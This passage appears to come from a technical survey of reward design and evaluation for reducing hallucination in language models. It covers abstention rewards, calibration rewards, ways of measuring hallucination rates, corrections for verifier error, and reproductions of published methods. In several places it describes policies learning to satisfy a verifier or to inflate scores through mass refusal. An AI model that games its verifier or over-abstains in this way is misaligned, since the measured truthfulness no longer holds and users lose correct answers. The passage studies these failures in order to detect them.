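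The formula for the ideal policy shows how the penalty does this. Suppose the model cannot tell whether its answer is right but has confidence *p* in it. Abstaining then earns 1 − *p* more than answering on average, so training multiplies the odds of abstaining by e^((1−*p*)/β). If the original model abstained 1% of the time, the ideal policy would abstain this often:

| Confidence in the answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
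|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 60% |
| 80% | 7% | Almost always |
| 50% | 60% | Almost always |
| 20% | 97% | Almost always |

With a strong penalty, the policy abstains when it is unsure and keeps nearly all its confident answers, much as Qwen3-8B did on PopQA, but a weak penalty leads it to withhold good answers too. At a penalty of 0.001, the value listed for the main run, the ideal policy would abstain almost every time, even when 99% confident. The trained model still answered 45% of PopQA questions and 73% of GPQA questions, probably because training stopped well before it reached that policy. Anyone who trains longer with Binary RAR should therefore track the number of correct answers closely, and could make abstaining earn less than a correct answer.

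### TruthRL's three-level reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. They compared this reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. They call this second reward "binary", but it treats abstaining the opposite way from Binary RAR. The table shows averages over the four tests.

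| Training | With retrieved documents: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Without documents: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, it also made wrong answers more common than before training. With documents, the three-level reward produced 7.8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

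The model abstained mostly where it should. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly. The right-or-wrong policy was wrong nearly every time. Training also didn't harm the model's maths skills, and its accuracy on the GSM8K test rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. The last two columns both give CRAG scores, but one deducts a point for each wrong answer, as in the paper, and the other deducts three.

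| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. The researchers conclude that a neutral reward works best, but their main score penalizes errors by the same amount as that reward. If the score deducts three points for an error, the reward of 0.5 does best. A trainer should therefore decide how harmful a wrong answer is before choosing the reward.

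They also tried to measure in advance what the model knew. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, gave the model 1 for abstaining on that question and −1 for anything else. This slightly lowered the average score, from 25.6 to 23.2, perhaps because these measurements went out of date as the model improved.

### How abstention can take over

A three-level reward can also make a model stop answering. Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers, one abstention and no correct answers. Under TruthRL's reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups like this dominate what the model learns about abstention early in training, when it still gets many questions wrong. The model then abstains so often that whole groups contain only abstentions. Every response in such a group gets the same reward,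 so learning stops, even on questions the model could have learned to answer.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its full title indicates that the KL penalty can also fail. This is plausibly because trainers estimate the penalty from the policy's own samples, and a policy that always abstains produces almost no examples of the answers it has stopped giving.

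Wei and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced their LLM verifier with a simple rule-based one. The model gave almost no correct answers on CRAG and abstained about 96% of the time. Rules of this kind often reject correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering would rarely have earned a reward. The model's hallucination rate was only 3.6%, and it would have ranked best on that measure alone.

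Some newer methods adjust the credit for abstaining during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and sets the basic reward for abstaining to 1 minus that chance. The basic reward is therefore 0.9 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.2 on one it gets right 80% of the time. The method then lowers the reward if the model abstains too often across a batch and raises it if the model abstains too rarely. A simpler precaution is to train for accuracy first and introduce the penalty for wrong answers once most groups contain some correct answers, though none of these studies tested that order.

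### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold during training, a trainer can teach the model to report how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

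$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10% confidence.

This reward encourages both honest confidence and correct answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

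Not every confidence score has this property. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a 50% guess would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Doubling the weight of the squared term causes a similar problem: an answer with a 25% chance of being right would earn −0.125 on average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* concludes that correctness needs more weight than the confidence score. Even with RLCR's equal weights, *p*² is almost flat near zero, so on very hard questions the policy gains little from a small improvement in accuracy.

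Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often lack the evidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show averages across six tests on other subjects.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error |
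|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. On unfamiliar tests, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, but training on correctness alone made confidence less accurate than it was before training. Using a second large model to predict whether each answer was right worked nearly as well on HotpotQA, where it was off by 7 points on average, but it was off by 24 points on the unfamiliar tests and required running both models.

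RLCR did not reduce the number of wrong answers on HotpotQA, but it lets a developer hide or flag answers below a chosen confidence threshold and change that threshold later without retraining. How well this works depends on how often wrong answers get lower confidence than correct ones. Across pairs of one correct and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the model gave the correct answer higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any threshold will therefore let through some errors and block some correct answers.

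Long answers need a judgement about each claim, since a model may know where someone was born but not when. *Only Say What You Know* applies the threshold formula to parts of an answer. It labels each step in the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of the step's claims that VeriScore marks as supported, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples then trains the model to write both the labels and the shorter answer.

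For Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered the score for the number of supported claims from 79.4 to 73.1. Training the model to refuse whole questions instead cut its F1 from 65.6 to 30.2, though F1 counts every refusal as zero, even when refusing is right. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so part of the gain in precision may come from the model learning which claims VeriScore tends to accept.

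## Measuring a hallucination rate before and after training

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for at least three quantities: the share of claims that are false or unsupported, the share of responses with at least one such claim, and the share of questions that a model answers wrongly. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) count claims for prose and responses for computer code. Chen, Asai and colleagues count claims for long answers and wrongly answered questions for short ones. The same reported fall, say from 60% to 30%, can therefore mean different things in two papers.

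### Pooling claims or averaging over responses

There are also two ways to calculate the rate per claim. Suppose response *i* contains *n_i* claims, of which *f_i* are hallucinated, and there are *N* responses. A researcher can pool all the claims or calculate a rate for each response and average those:

$$H_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad H_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

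In this invented example, a model answers the same three prompts before and after training.

| | Before: false claims / all claims | After: false claims / all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4/40 (10%) | 2/20 (10%) |
| Response B | 5/10 (50%) | 8/20 (40%) |
| Response C | 0/10 (0%) | 0/10 (0%) |
| **All claims pooled** | **9/60 = 15%** | **10/50 = 20%** |
| **Average over responses** | **20%** | **17%** |
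| **Responses with a false claim** | **67%** | **67%** |

The pooled rate rises from 15% to 20% after training, even though no response has a higher error rate. It rises because the answer to B, the hardest prompt, got longer and now makes up more of the total claims. Averaging the error rate over responses gives each prompt the same weight regardless of length, so it is the better main measure for a before-and-after comparison. This average doesn't show that readers now see ten false claims instead of nine, so the number of false claims per response should be reported with it.

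Fan and colleagues check up to five randomly chosen claims from each response, which gives most responses equal weight. They argue that this keeps models comparable when some write more than others. This sampling does not show whether a model has started making fewer claims, so anyone training the model still needs to count supported claims.

Refusals need a rule too, because a response with no claims has no error rate. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are refusals and the other 70 have an average error rate of 20%. The overall rate is 20% if the researcher leaves the refusals out, as FActScore does. It is 14% if refusals count as free of errors and 44% if they count as entirely wrong. Amatya and colleagues use the last rule, giving responses with no claims a precision of zero. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but training often changes the number of refusals, so the choice of rule can easily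 affect the measured change in hallucination more than the reward does.

### Rates per question when the model abstains

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. After training, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered. The table shows this change under several measures in current use.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 40% | 30% |
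| Wrong, out of all questions | 60% | 20% |
| Unanswered | 0% | 50% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 29% |
| Correct minus wrong | −20 | +10 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After training, the hallucination rate falls by two thirds as a share of all questions but by only one third as a share of attempted questions, and the number of correct answers falls by a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses the fifth measure as its hallucination rate and the sixth as its net score. F1 is the same before and after training. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a set of 1,000 short questions from Google, defines F1 as the harmonic mean of the share correct out of all questions and the share correct out of attempted ones.

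The first three rows should always appear together, since the others can be calculated from them. The rate out of attempted questions shows whether the model abstains selectively. If the model had skipped a random half of the questions, it would have had about 20 right and 30 wrong, and this rate would have stayed at 60%.

A score that leaves out unanswered questions can rise even if the model gets no more questions right. When Amatya and colleagues tested a published KnowRL model, its score on SimpleQA rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but it abstained on most of the questions. A model that attempted 1,000 questions and got 20 right would show the same rise if it still got those 20 right but declined to answer 650 of the others.

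Three counts still can't show whether a model has lost knowledge or is abstaining on questions it could answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues separated the two by telling the model to guess. If its accuracy when told to guess is the same before and after training, but it gives fewer correct answers when free to abstain, training has only made it more cautious.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. With no instruction about guessing, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, after trying nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch AI began adding a note that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A trainer should use identical prompts before and after training, because a change in wording may otherwise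 look like an effect of training.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

A verifier's mistakes distort the measured rate. Suppose it flags a share *s* of the false claims and wrongly flags a share *w* of the true ones. If the true hallucination rate is *h*, the observed rate *o* is

$$o = s\,h + w\,(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{o-w}{s-w}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. If a verifier catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, observed rates of 45% before training and 30% after it imply these true rates:

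$$\frac{0.45-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.30-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 14\%$$

Training removed 60% of the hallucinations, but the raw figures show a drop of only a third. With this verifier, even a model that never hallucinated would have an observed rate of 20%.

The correction assumes that the verifier makes the same kinds of mistake before and after training. This is doubtful when the reward came from a similar verifier, because the policy may have learned to write in a style that the verifier accepts. Suppose the true rate stays at 36%, but the verifier now wrongly flags only 5% of true claims:

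| | True rate | True claims wrongly flagged | Observed rate | Rate corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 20% | 45% | 36% |
| After training | 36% | 5% | 35% | 22% |

The model is no more truthful than before, but its observed hallucination rate falls by 10 points. The correction increases this apparent improvement to 14 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead in points.

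| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts got the direction wrong, and the shared correction made the result much worse. This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's *J*, which is *s* − *w* in the notation above. It is 0 for a judge that flags right and wrong answers equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which relies more on the human labels, at least got the direction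 right.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* with an interval for each model, along with the difference between the two. A shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. On maths questions, the difference in *J* was compatible with zero and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### The human audit

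The verifier's error rates have to come from people who check a sample of claims, and they have to do this for both models. A sound audit has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts, choose responses at random and take a few claims from each.
2. Mix the claims together, hiding which model wrote each one and what the verifier decided.
3. Have two people check every claim against the evidence and settle their disagreements.
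4. Calculate the verifier's error rates separately for each model.

Hiding the judge's verdicts from annotators is easy to overlook. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended items that don't exist in the catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, which biases their labels towards it.

An audit that is too small can produce impossible corrected rates. In the same study, one dataset had only three labelled examples of items from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

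In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, partly because the corrected accuracy is 0% and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The verifier described above would need more labels for an interval that narrow. The next table shows the 95% margins from 200 audited claims per model, assuming that the claims are independent and that the verifier has scored a very large number of other claims.

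| Method | Before training (true rate 36%) | After training (true rate 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's rate, corrected with the formula | ±7.3 points | ±7.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.6 points | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±4.1 points |

When people audit a fresh random sample of claims from each model, the share they find false is a more precise estimate than the correction formula gives. Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, where none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. The formula is mainly useful because it lets a researcher reuse an old audit as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but training may well change them.

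PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the verifier to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(o_{\text{all}} - o_{\text{audit}})$$

Here *h*_audit is the share of audited claims that people found to be false, and *o*_audit and *o*_all are the shares that the verifier flagged in the audit and in the full test. Suppose people find that 16% of the audited claims are false, and the verifier flags 32% of the audited claims but 30% of all claims. The audit then probably contains slightly too many false claims, and with λ = 0.4 the estimate falls to 16% − 0.4 × (32% − 30%) = 15.2%. The method sets λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, so if the verifier is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is essentially the human one. Lee and colleagues warn that this family of methods is biased if the audited claims have a different error rate from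 the full test, so the sample must be random.

The cost of checking claims by hand depends heavily on the subject. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, because they had to read the academic papers first. If each student spent ten hours, that is about five minutes per claim. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, one person's check would cost about $30 per response, and having two people check 200 claims from each of two models would cost about $2,000. That is small compared with the cost of many training runs, so cost is a poor reason to skip the audit.

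The students' labels also show how well verifiers do on difficult material. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each pair agreed about whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's verifier and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

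The correction needs two error rates, which can't be calculated from an agreement figure alone. If 80% of claims are hallucinated, a verifier that flags every claim agrees with people 80% of the time. Human labels also contain mistakes, as the students' disagreements with one another show.

### How certain the difference is

Claims in the same response are not independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten facts wrong at once. If 250 responses contain 20 claims each and 30% of the claims are false, treating all 5,000 claims as independent gives a 95% interval of ±1.3 points. With a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same response, the data are equivalent to about 1,040 independent claims, and the correct interval is ±2.8 points. The same applies to audits, so checking five claims from each of 40 responses is better than checking 20 claims from each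 of ten.

The simplest solution is to resample whole responses, a procedure called the bootstrap. A program draws 250 prompts at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' responses to each prompt it draws. It calculates the difference in hallucination rate between the two models, then repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

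Keeping the pairs together matters because some prompts are hard for both models. If the per-response differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for 250 pairs is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{250}} \approx \pm\,3.1 \text{ points}$$

If each model's rates also have a standard deviation of 25 points, testing each model on a different set of 250 prompts would widen the interval to ±4.4 points. A trainer would need 1,000 prompts to halve the paired interval.

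For short questions with a right or wrong answer, Amatya and colleagues use McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and checks whether one model got more of them right than chance would explain. Amatya and colleagues also correct for testing several methods on several measures, since about one in 20 comparisons would otherwise look significant at the 5% level even if no method had any effect.

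The interval should also account for uncertainty in the verifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether peer reviewers' comments are similar, shows how to do this. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resamples whole papers and recalculates the raw rate. It also draws new values for the judge's two error rates, with a spread that reflects the number of labels used to estimate them, and then applies the correction formula. A trainer can do the same by resampling prompts instead of papers.

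This extra uncertainty can be large. In the earlier example, the observed rate fell by 15 ± 3.1 points with 250 paired responses. Correcting for the verifier's errors gives 21 ± 4.4 points if its error rates are known exactly, but about 21 ± 11 if they are estimated from 200 audited claims per model. Auditing 500 claims per model would narrow this to ±8. Once the test set has a few hundred prompts, adding human labels may therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding prompts.

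Published rates often lack the information needed for any of this. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figure changed to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, setup and run. Two Stanford researchers noted that the accompanying technical document doesn't give the number of test items. With 200 independent items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about ±2.8 points, so sampling error could easily explain the change to 2%. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about ±0.6 points, and the change would need another explanation.

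### What current benchmarks catch

A trainer should test mainly on prompts that resemble the model's intended use, but public benchmarks help to show whether an improvement extends further. They look for different kinds of error:

| Benchmark | Task | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and code | Invented sources, real sources that don't support the claim, and invented software functions | Missing information |
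| FACTS | Four tests: answering from memory, with search, from a document and about images | Errors in several settings | A decline in one setting, if only the average is reported |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 short factual questions | Wrong answers from memory | Errors in long answers |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software | Guessing when the model should abstain | Errors in long answers |
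| LongFact | Open questions that need long answers | Claims that search results don't support | Errors on obscure subjects |

HalluHard is the most demanding of these for long answers. It has 950 opening questions, and another language model writes two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Outside the coding questions, the verifier can search up to five times for each claim it checks and read full web pages and PDFs, whereas SAFE, the usual verifier for LongFact, uses only search snippets.

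The second check finds many errors that the first would miss. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. In tests of GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which has since been superseded, web search cut the share of research claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% still had content that the source did not support, down from 73.8%.

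Testing over several turns shows whether mistakes persist. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. However, HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so a policy trained to write accurate answers without citations could score badly for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to compare obscure subjects with invented ones. Models tended to abstain when an artwork or paper did not exist, but often guessed when it was real but obscure. A test that used only invented subjects would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

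LongFact is now too easy for the strongest models. Its questions mostly concern well-documented topics, and Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family in 2025, even without web search. LongFact can still detect changes in small models. Like other tests that count supported claims, it can give credit for true statements that don't address the question.

The overall FACTS score, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as the average accuracy across its four tests, is a poor target for a single reward. If training on supplied documents raised the document test by 8 points and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by only 2 points, so the four results are more informative separately. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified uses a prompt that nearly eliminates abstention, so it measures what a model knows but not whether the model has learned to withhold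 a bad guess.

AA-Omniscience measures this, and its results for recent models show why one rate is not enough. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The benchmark's page publishes the leading scores on each measure. The other figures in the table are approximate because they are derived from those scores and the benchmark's definitions.

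| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, yet is not among the top three for net score. It presumably abstains on many more questions.

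Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorized the public ones. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anyone with a baseline from the older version would need to retest the original model on version 1.1 before comparing it with the trained one.

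## Testing whether the reward caused the improvement

Training usually changes several things at once, so a drop in hallucination rate may not be entirely due to the reward. For example, before starting reinforcement learning, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned Llama to imitate the most precise one. This step raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.1%. Nearly half of the 23-point gain came before the model received any reward.

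### An experiment that isolates the reward

A trainer can find out what a reward does by training several copies of one model that differ only in the reward. If the reward combines factual precision, coverage and relevance, this takes seven versions:

| Version | Compare with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | Every trained version | Whether training helped at all |
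| Holistic preference reward | All three scores | Whether separate scores work better than one overall judgement |
| Factual precision alone | All three scores | What the other scores restore, and how much accuracy they cost |
| All three scores | No reinforcement learning | The total effect of the reward |
| All but one score (three versions) | All three scores | What each score contributes |

The version without reinforcement learning should be the checkpoint from which all the other versions start training. Otherwise, the measured effect of the reward will include the effect of any earlier fine-tuning.

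The trained versions need the same prompts, the same number of answers per prompt and the same number of updates. In the HARPO study, Yu and colleagues trained one version with a hallucination reward on only summaries and factual questions, and another with a writing reward on only creative-writing prompts, so either the reward or the prompts could explain why the two models ended up so different. A factuality score may need searches that a preference score doesn't, so versions with the same number of updates can use different amounts of resources. The simplest approach is to keep the updates equal and report resource use separately.

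Each version should also get the same number of attempts at choosing weights and a KL penalty, and the same rule for picking the final checkpoint, because researchers will otherwise spend more effort on the version they hope will win. All rewards should arrive at the end of the answer, since more frequent feedback may explain part of the advantage of separate scores in Fine-Grained RLHF.

Training each version with several random seeds helps show whether an improvement is larger than the chance variation between runs. Reinforcement learning samples answers at random, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points. Five runs of each version would narrow this to about ±2.5. Resampling the test prompts doesn't capture this variation,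 because it keeps the trained models fixed. Six trained versions with five seeds each require 30 runs, which is feasible for small models and short runs. Amatya and colleagues needed only about 140 GPU-hours to train five methods on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Testing with a judge and an evidence source that were not used in training helps detect a policy that has only learned what one verifier accepts. *KuaFu* used a stronger, independent judge, and the share of answers that judge rated fully correct rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the paper's LLM judges, with a kappa between 0.72 and 0.91.

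Testing on unseen topics rules out the possibility that the model improved by learning particular facts or getting used to one kind of question. Llama 4 wrote Meta's training questions after seeing examples from LongFact, though not from the part used for testing. The trained model also had its highest win rate on LongFact, so familiar questions may explain some of that success.

Tests of helpfulness and other skills show whether the model became more accurate by getting worse at something else. These tests are just as necessary for the version trained with a preference reward, which can also lose other skills. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's overall rating, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 86.1% to 74.3%. When they trained it with Binary RAR instead, the score fell only to 84.7%.

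Each trained version should also score higher on its own reward than the starting model does. If it doesn't, the optimizer failed, and the results can't be used to judge whether the reward was good.

### Five published methods, rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. They first rebuilt each method as closely to the original as they could, and none reproduced in full. FactGRPO is their name for Meta's method.

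| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, relative to ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO | Precision, biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO | Precision, general instructions | +19.5 | +2.8 |
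| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision on questions it should know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that 55.4% of the facts in Llama-2 7B's biographies were correct when it could look things up, compared with 39.1% when it wrote from memory. But when they used DPO to make the model prefer the looked-up biographies to those it wrote from memory, its accuracy from memory fell to 23.5%. The training had probably led it to state the kind of fact that it hadn't learned. FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers whenever an instruction calls for facts. It then runs DPO on two sets of preference pairs, one chosen for following instructions and the other for factual precision.

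FLAME is one of the few methods that researchers have tested against a holistic reward, because its comparison model had ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO with a single preference score. DPO with the single score lowered the biography score from 44.7 to 42.3 in the original experiment with Llama-2 70B, and from 53.9 to 51.6 in the reproduction. When factuality pairs were added, the biography score still fell during preference training, but only by 1.6 points in the original and 0.4 in the reproduction. Of FLAME's published advantage of 5.6 points over the comparison model, 4.8 came from the fine-tuning stage.

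Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness, as its win rate was only 37.7%. However, they had to replace reward models that Meta never released and a judge that OpenAI has retired, and either change could have affected this result.

FactAlign labels each answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and adds similar labels for individual sentences. The model then trains on these labels over several rounds. The released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from, and its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). The gain was 3.1 points when Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence, so it did not depend on one source. Retraining a smaller model failed, but this run left out the general preference data used in the original training. FactAlign also reported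 no gain without that data.

KnowRL gives some credit for refusals and for accurate reasoning. The improvement in its released model reproduced, but only because the score leaves refusals out of the denominator:

| 500 SimpleQA questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Correct, out of attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |

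After training with KnowRL, the model's correct answers fell from nine to two, while its accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled. The higher accuracy could be chance, because a model that got 2% of its attempts right would get at least two out of 35 right about 15% of the time. KnowRL also reduced wrong answers from 440 to 33, but a model that refused every question would have given none.

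KnowRL was also sensitive to its training setup. When Amatya and colleagues followed the paper's full recipe, the model refused only 0.2% of training questions by the end. Four other runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. Those runs either skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper.

FAITH samples several answers from the model for each training question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model has learned the answer. It adds this estimate to the prompt and trains the model using PPO, with a reward that depends on the estimate. A final stage corrects the model's answers using retrieved information. The published gain is about 10 points with this stage, but the gain without it is only 1.2, so most of FAITH's improvement came from retrieval. Amatya and colleagues had to omit the retrieval stage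 because they lacked the data for it.

The researchers who ran the reproduction wrote to all five original teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time the reproduction appeared, supplying the missing data and confirming that it had lost one of the configuration files.

### The same methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 general instructions that call for facts. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore graded the long ones. This comparison is fairer than one between published results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward because each method kept its own training data and fine-tuning stage.

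The share of wrong answers in the table is calculated from the published shares of correct and declined answers. The F1 scores count only claims relevant to the request.

| Method | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct | Biographies, precision | Biographies, F1 | General instructions, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% |
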